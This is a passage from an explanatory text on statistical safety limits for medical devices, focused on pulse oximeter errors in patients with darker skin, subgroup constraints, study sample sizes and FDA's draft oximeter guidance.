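Silent testing avoids the problem, since staff can't react to scores they don't see. But it can't show how staff respond to alerts, and a hospital can't easily go back to it once doctors depend on the software. A randomised comparison, in which only some patients' doctors receive alerts, measures the effect on patients directly, but it needs many patients if the outcome is death.

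### Repeated looks at the data

A hospital that monitors its software will check the results repeatedly, and each check can raise a false alarm. Suppose it tests each month's data separately, using a test that wrongly reports a problem 5% of the time. A safe system then has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

An unsafe system can also pass if it is checked repeatedly, just as extending a trial after a breach gives it a second chance. Pooling all the data collected so far makes the checks overlap, which slows the growth in errors but doesn't stop it.

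Sequential bounds stay valid however often the hospital looks. A simple version divides the permitted failure rate among all future checks, giving check number k

δₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)).

With δ = 5%, the first check gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long monitoring continues. But later checks need more data. At the twelfth check, showing that a harm rate is below 1% takes 801 event-free cases, compared with 299 for a single test planned in advance. More refined sequential bounds need less data.

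Expert review is slow, so some methods combine it with automated labels. *CENTRY* describes one by Zhang and colleagues that uses many automated labels and a few true ones to calculate a lower bound on the current risk. The bound is valid at every check, and the monitor raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the limit. This keeps false alarms rare, but the absence of an alarm does not show that the risk is below the limit. If the limit is 2% and the interval for the true rate runs from 1% to 6%, the monitor raises no alarm, although the rate could be three times the limit. To show that the constraint still holds, the hospital must also calculate an upper bound.

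## Pulse oximeters and patients with darker skin

A device can meet a safety limit at every hospital and still exceed it for one group of patients. A subgroup constraint therefore requires P(R > τ) ≤ ε in each named group separately. Pulse oximeters are a useful test case because researchers can check their readings against a blood test. Several large comparisons have found dangerous errors more often in patients with darker skin.

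A pulse oximeter usually clips onto a fingertip. It estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen, by shining red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than haemoglobin without it. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the device can separate the part of the signal that pulses from the steady absorption by skin and bone. It then calculates

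ratio = (pulsing part / steady part, for red light) / (pulsing part / steady part, for infrared light)

and converts the ratio to a saturation using a curve based on measurements from volunteers. Dividing by the steady part should cancel the light that skin absorbs, but pigment still seems to affect the result. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* also lists poor circulation, cold skin and nail polish as sources of error.

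Errors in pulse oximeter readings can affect any algorithm that uses them. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) studied devices that the National Health Service in England gave to covid-19 patients at home. The health service told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Software that applied these rules would raise no alarm for a patient with a true saturation of 91% and a reading of 95%. Developers who tested the software only against recorded readings would not see the mistake, just as they can miss an X-ray error that appears in both the software's output and its labels.

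### Reassuring readings in patients with low oxygen

The dangerous event is a reassuring reading in a patient whose arterial oxygen is low. For patients with a reading of 92% to 96%, let R be how far the true saturation is below 88%. With τ = 0, the constraint P(R > 0) ≤ ε limits how often these patients have a true saturation below 88%.

In 2020, researchers estimated this probability from American hospital records. They matched oximeter readings from patients recorded as Black or White with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of each reading. The table gives the share of readings between 92% and 96% for which the true saturation was below 88%.

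| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 5.3% |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) | 7.3% |

The Michigan results barely changed after adjusting for patients' age, sex and circulation. NEJM Journal Watch describes a later analysis of more than 128,000 pairs of measurements from three medical centres, which also found hidden low oxygen more often in Black patients. Such errors can directly affect treatment. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching paper for doctors, gives the example of a hospital sending a Black patient home with a falsely high reading of 92%.

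Those analyses relied on recorded race, whereas Martin and colleagues measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light. They studied 903 patients on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units between 2022 and 2024, and deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin. Staff put two of five fingertip oximeters on each patient just before taking a routine blood sample, which produced 11,018 pairs of readings and blood results.

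The instrument reports lightness L* and yellowness b*, which give the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan( (L* − 50)/b* ).

A higher angle means lighter skin. For the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher at an angle of −44° (dark skin) than at 46° (light skin), depending on the device.

Even a shift this small can change many decisions when saturation is near a decision threshold. Suppose a device's random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a patient's true saturation is 92%. Without bias, the reading exceeds 94% about 16% of the time. This rises to 31% if the device reads 1 point too high, and to 40% if it reads 1.5 points too high.

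Martin and colleagues found that when the true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common in these patients. All five devices read too low at high saturations, so the upward shift from darker skin could make those readings more accurate. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse in darker skin.

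Their rates are not directly comparable with the American ones because the denominators differ. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have low oxygen, an oximeter misses ten of them, and 500 patients have reassuring readings. The oximeter misses 50% of patients with low oxygen, but only 2% of the reassuring readings are wrong. A designer needs the first figure to estimate how many patients an alarm will miss, while a doctor looking at a reassuring reading needs the second.

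### Overall, group and difference limits

A device can meet an overall constraint despite a high error rate in a small group. If 10% of patients face a 12% error rate and the other 90% face 4.2%, the total is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4.2% = 4.98%, which is within a 5% limit. The mix of patients can also decide whether a device passes. In the Michigan data, Black patients supplied 21% of the readings and the overall error rate was 5.3%. If they had supplied 10%, with each group's error rate unchanged, the overall rate would have been 4.4%.

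A regulator could limit the overall rate, the rate in every group, or the difference between groups. The table applies all three to invented devices, with limits of 5%, 5% and 2 percentage points. The smaller group again makes up 10% of patients.

| Error rate, smaller group | Error rate, larger group | Overall limit | Limit in every group | Difference limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4.2% | Pass (4.98%) | Fail | Fail |
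| 5.5% | 4.9% | Pass (4.96%) | Fail | Pass |
| 4.9% | 1% | Pass (1.39%) | Pass | Fail |
| 12% | 12% | Fail (12%) | Fail | Pass |

The best argument for an overall limit is that every injured patient counts equally. If one group makes up 10% of patients, a device with error rates of 6% in that group and 1% in the other harms 15 patients in 1,000, while a device with a 4.9% error rate in both groups harms 49. Under a 5% limit for each group, the first device would fail and the second would pass. An overall limit also needs the least data and doesn't require deciding which groups to name.

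A low error rate among other people does little to protect a patient. Limiting the error rate in every group prevents a manufacturer from offsetting bad results in one group with good results in another. If the rate in each group stays below 5%, the overall rate does too, even when the mix of patients changes. A hospital with many dark-skinned patients can therefore rely on the limit as much as a hospital with few.

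A limit on the difference between groups' error rates addresses unequal treatment even when both rates are below the absolute safety limit. In the table's third device, the smaller group faces almost five times the error rate of the larger one, although both rates are acceptable. Such a gap may recur in every device a patient encounters, and it prevents doctors from interpreting the same reading the same way for everyone. But the device with 12% errors in both groups would pass a difference limit, so that limit makes sense only alongside an absolute one.

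Whether a real oximeter passes also depends on the limit chosen. The table shows how often two of the English devices gave a reading above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower. The approximate figures follow from the ranges that Martin and colleagues report across the five devices.

| Oximeter | Light skin | Dark skin | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest misses in light skin | 1.2% | About 8% | About 7 points | 6 to 7 |
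| Most misses in either group | 26.9% | 62.2% | 35.3 points | 2.3 |

If 90% of users had light skin and 10% had dark skin, the first device would miss about 2% overall. It would meet a 5% limit on the overall rate, but not a 5% limit applied to each group separately or a 5-point limit on the difference between groups. The second device would fail all three. A regulator who instead limited the ratio between groups to 3 would reject the first device and accept the second, even though the second misses far more cases of low oxygen in both groups.

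The Epic sepsis model gives a similar result. It missed 38% of sepsis cases at Tufts Medicine, which would pass an overall limit of 40%. But it missed 65% in patients under 34 and 33% in those over 69, so it would fail if the 40% limit applied to each group, or if the groups' rates could differ by at most 10 points. The hospitals could lower the alert threshold for younger patients, but this would cause more false alerts.

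### Proving safety in every group

The 59 event-free patients that support a 5% limit at 95% confidence cover only one group. With eight groups, the Bonferroni correction leaves a δ of 0.625% for each, and the required number is

n = ln(0.00625)/ln(0.95) = 98.9,

so each group needs 99 patients and the study needs 792.

The correction is necessary when a regulator wants to approve the device for some groups and not others. But if the regulator approves the device only when every group passes, 59 patients per group are enough, because a device that is unsafe in even one group has at most a 5% chance of approval, as with the clauses of the glucose monitor rule.

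The test needs more than 59 patients per group to pass good devices reliably. A device with a true error rate of 1% in every group has only a 55% chance of producing no errors among 59 patients in one group, and less than a 1% chance of doing so in all eight. With 208 patients per group, or 1,664 in total, the test can allow up to five errors in each group, and the same device passes in all eight about 86% of the time.

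Limiting the difference between two groups' error rates can require even more patients, because both rates are uncertain and the uncertainties combine. If the true error rate is 4% in both groups, an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the difference is below 2 percentage points requires about 1,190 patients in each group.

For missed cases of low oxygen, these figures count only patients whose oxygen is actually low. In the English study, 95 of 5,656 blood samples had a saturation below 88%. If those samples were spread evenly over the patients, only about 16 came from people in the darkest category. Assuming the samples were independent, an oximeter that caught all 16 could still have a miss rate as high as 17%. At the same rate of low readings, collecting 59 low-oxygen samples from one group would take about 3,500 blood tests.

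### Overlapping groups

Suppose a study uses three categories of skin tone, two sexes and four age bands, and the constraint applies to each of these nine groups separately. Each patient counts towards three groups. With the Bonferroni correction, each group needs 102 patients, so a balanced study could cover all nine with 408 people, 102 in each age band.

But a device could pass the test among women and among patients with dark skin, yet fail it among dark-skinned women. If its error rate is 9% in dark-skinned women and 0.5% in everyone else, the rate for all dark-skinned patients is 4.75% when half of them are women. Protecting every combination requires 24 groups of 121 patients, or 2,904 people. Adding good or poor circulation doubles the number of groups to 48 and raises the requirement to 134 patients per group, or 6,432 people. If one combination makes up only 1% of patients, a study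 that recruits at random would need about 13,400 people to find enough of them.

The combination of dark skin and poor circulation is a realistic concern. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that poor circulation worsens the bias related to skin tone. A study that checks skin tone and circulation separately could miss this effect.

### Borrowing strength between groups

A study can need fewer patients if it uses results from one group to improve the estimate for another, as shrinkage does for hospitals. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. Suppose a study estimates the average error in each of five equally spaced skin-tone groups, with 40 patients per group. If the average error changes linearly from the lightest group to the darkest, fitting a line makes the estimate for the darkest group as precise as if that group had 67 patients. The estimate for the middle group becomes as precise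 as if it had all 200, because it has neighbours on both sides.

The drawback is that this method assumes average error changes in a straight line across the skin-tone groups. If the device actually reads 3 points too high in the darkest group and has no bias in the other four, the fitted line gives an average error of 1.8 points for the darkest group. Adding more patients would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

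Martin and colleagues used a more flexible model, which treated skin tone as a continuous quantity and fitted a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The estimate for each skin tone therefore draws on data from patients with similar skin tones, but the effect can change direction along the scale. The model also let the effect of skin tone vary with the oximeter and with true saturation, but it had no separate adjustment for each combination of the two. It therefore assumed that, on the model's scale, the effect changes with saturation in the same way for all five devices. An unusual device that misread only very dark skin at very low saturation could look safer than it is.

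It is reasonable to use data from other groups when estimating a trend across skin tones. But when a study applies a safety limit to one small group, it should also report that group's own results, as with hospital rates that have been shrunk toward the overall average.

### FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* proposed new tests for oximeters in January 2025. The guidance will not be binding, even when final. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard requires measurements from only ten people and sets no requirement for skin tone. If none of the ten had a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

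The draft recommends at least 150 healthy adults and 3,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood results. Researchers lower each volunteer's blood oxygen to as little as 70% in a laboratory, which produces many more low readings than routine hospital care. They match the volunteer's forehead to the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin tones, and measure the individual typology angle. At least 25% of volunteers must fall in each of three groups: tones 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. In the darkest group, at least half must have an angle of −50° or lower.

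The middle group, tones 5 to 7, is broad. Based on the colour values in the draft's appendix, its angles run from about 50° down to −20°, which spans light to brown in Martin and colleagues' categories. The draft also tests the trend over the continuous angle, which partly compensates for this.

A device should meet three criteria with statistical significance:

1. Its root-mean-square error over all volunteers is below 3 percentage points.
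2. The largest difference in average error between the three Monk groups is below 3.5 points at true saturations of 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points above 85%.
3. The difference in average error over a 100-degree change in skin angle meets the same limits.

The first criterion is an overall limit, and the others are difference limits. None of them limits the probability of a dangerous error, and none is an absolute limit for each group. The root-mean-square error combines the average error (bias) with random variation:

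root-mean-square error = √( bias² + SD² ).

If the standard deviation is 2 points, a bias of 1 point raises the root-mean-square error only from 2.0 to about 2.2, although the same bias almost doubled the missed readings in the earlier example. A device can also meet all three criteria even if its random errors are larger in one group. Suppose the average error is zero in every group, but the root-mean-square error is 3.3 in the darkest quarter of volunteers and 2.4 in the rest. The overall root-mean-square error is then about 2.65, which is under the limit.

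Martin and colleagues also criticize the root-mean-square error, which they found did not reveal important differences by skin tone. They suggest that the 1.5-point limit may be too loose. Manufacturers still promote the measure. In July 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reported an accuracy of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for a newly cleared sensor. That is a good overall figure, but a buyer would also need the rate of missed low readings in each group.

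The sample is also too small to prove a 5% exceedance limit in every group. With 150 volunteers, the darkest group may contain only 38 people. Even if none of them had a dangerous error, the 95% upper bound on the share of such people who would have one is 7.6%. Proving the limit takes at least 59 people in the group, or 236 volunteers in total if the group makes up a quarter of the study. As with glucose monitors, taking about 20 pairs of measurements from each volunteer does not make up for having too few volunteers.

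RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reported that more than 50 groups and individuals commented on the draft. Two device-industry trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, argued that it departs from the international standards it refers to. AdvaMed also argued that FDA had increased the testing requirements without sufficient reason. The concern about conflicting standards is reasonable, since companies could have to test the same device twice. But a study of ten people can't compare skin-tone groups reliably, so the statistical case for a much larger study is strong.

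The draft also leaves two gaps that a larger laboratory study would not close. First, tests on healthy volunteers can't show how a device performs in patients with both dark skin and poor circulation. Second, Healthcare Dive reported that the draft excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, including many sold in pharmacies and online. FDA updated its separate policy on wellness products in January 2026, and according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, more wearable devices that estimate oxygen saturation may now qualify.

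FDA accepted comments on the draft until 10 March 2025, but progress since then has been slow. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* placed oximeters on an "Under Construction" list, below its two priority lists. FDA published its fiscal 2027 plans on 1 October 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising the oximeter guidance, which was still a draft, was among the second-tier priorities. The fiscal 2026 document gives a target of acting on 80% of drafts within three years of the end of the comment period, which for this one would be March 2028.

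### Race as a stand-in for skin tone

Researchers often use race as a proxy for skin tone because hospitals record race but rarely record skin tone. Existing records let them study thousands of past patients at little cost. But *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* calls self-reported race a misleading proxy, partly because skin tones vary widely within Black and Asian Indian communities.

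A racial average can understate the risk for people with the darkest skin. Suppose 60% of the patients recorded as Black have dark skin and a 17% error rate, while the other 40% have lighter skin and a 3.8% error rate. The group's average would be 11.7%, the same as in the Michigan data. A device could pass a 12% limit for Black patients even though most of them face a 17% error rate.

Racial categories can also leave out affected patients. In the English study, 455 of the 903 patients had brown or dark skin, but hospitals had recorded only 177 patients as Black and had recorded no ethnic group for another 166. Even if all 343 of these patients had brown or dark skin, at least 112 patients with brown or dark skin belonged to another ethnic group. A constraint that compared only Black and White patients would not cover them.

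Skin tone is also hard to measure. It varies between the forehead, hand and fingertip, and Martin and colleagues note that no method of measuring it is a gold standard. Visual scales can be unreliable, and *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* reports that data from the Open Oximetry Project support replacing the Fitzpatrick scale, an older system of six skin types. Two earlier studies of about 400 patients each assessed skin colour subjectively and reached opposite conclusions about whether it affected oximeter accuracy.

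Measured skin tone at the sensor is a better label than race for a limit on the device's error, because pigment is the suspected physical cause. Race is still relevant to a limit on harm from care as a whole, because Black patients may also wait longer for a blood test or receive different treatment after the same reading. A study that records only skin tone would not detect this. The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to collect both and warns that the Monk scale is not a proxy for racial and ethnic diversity.
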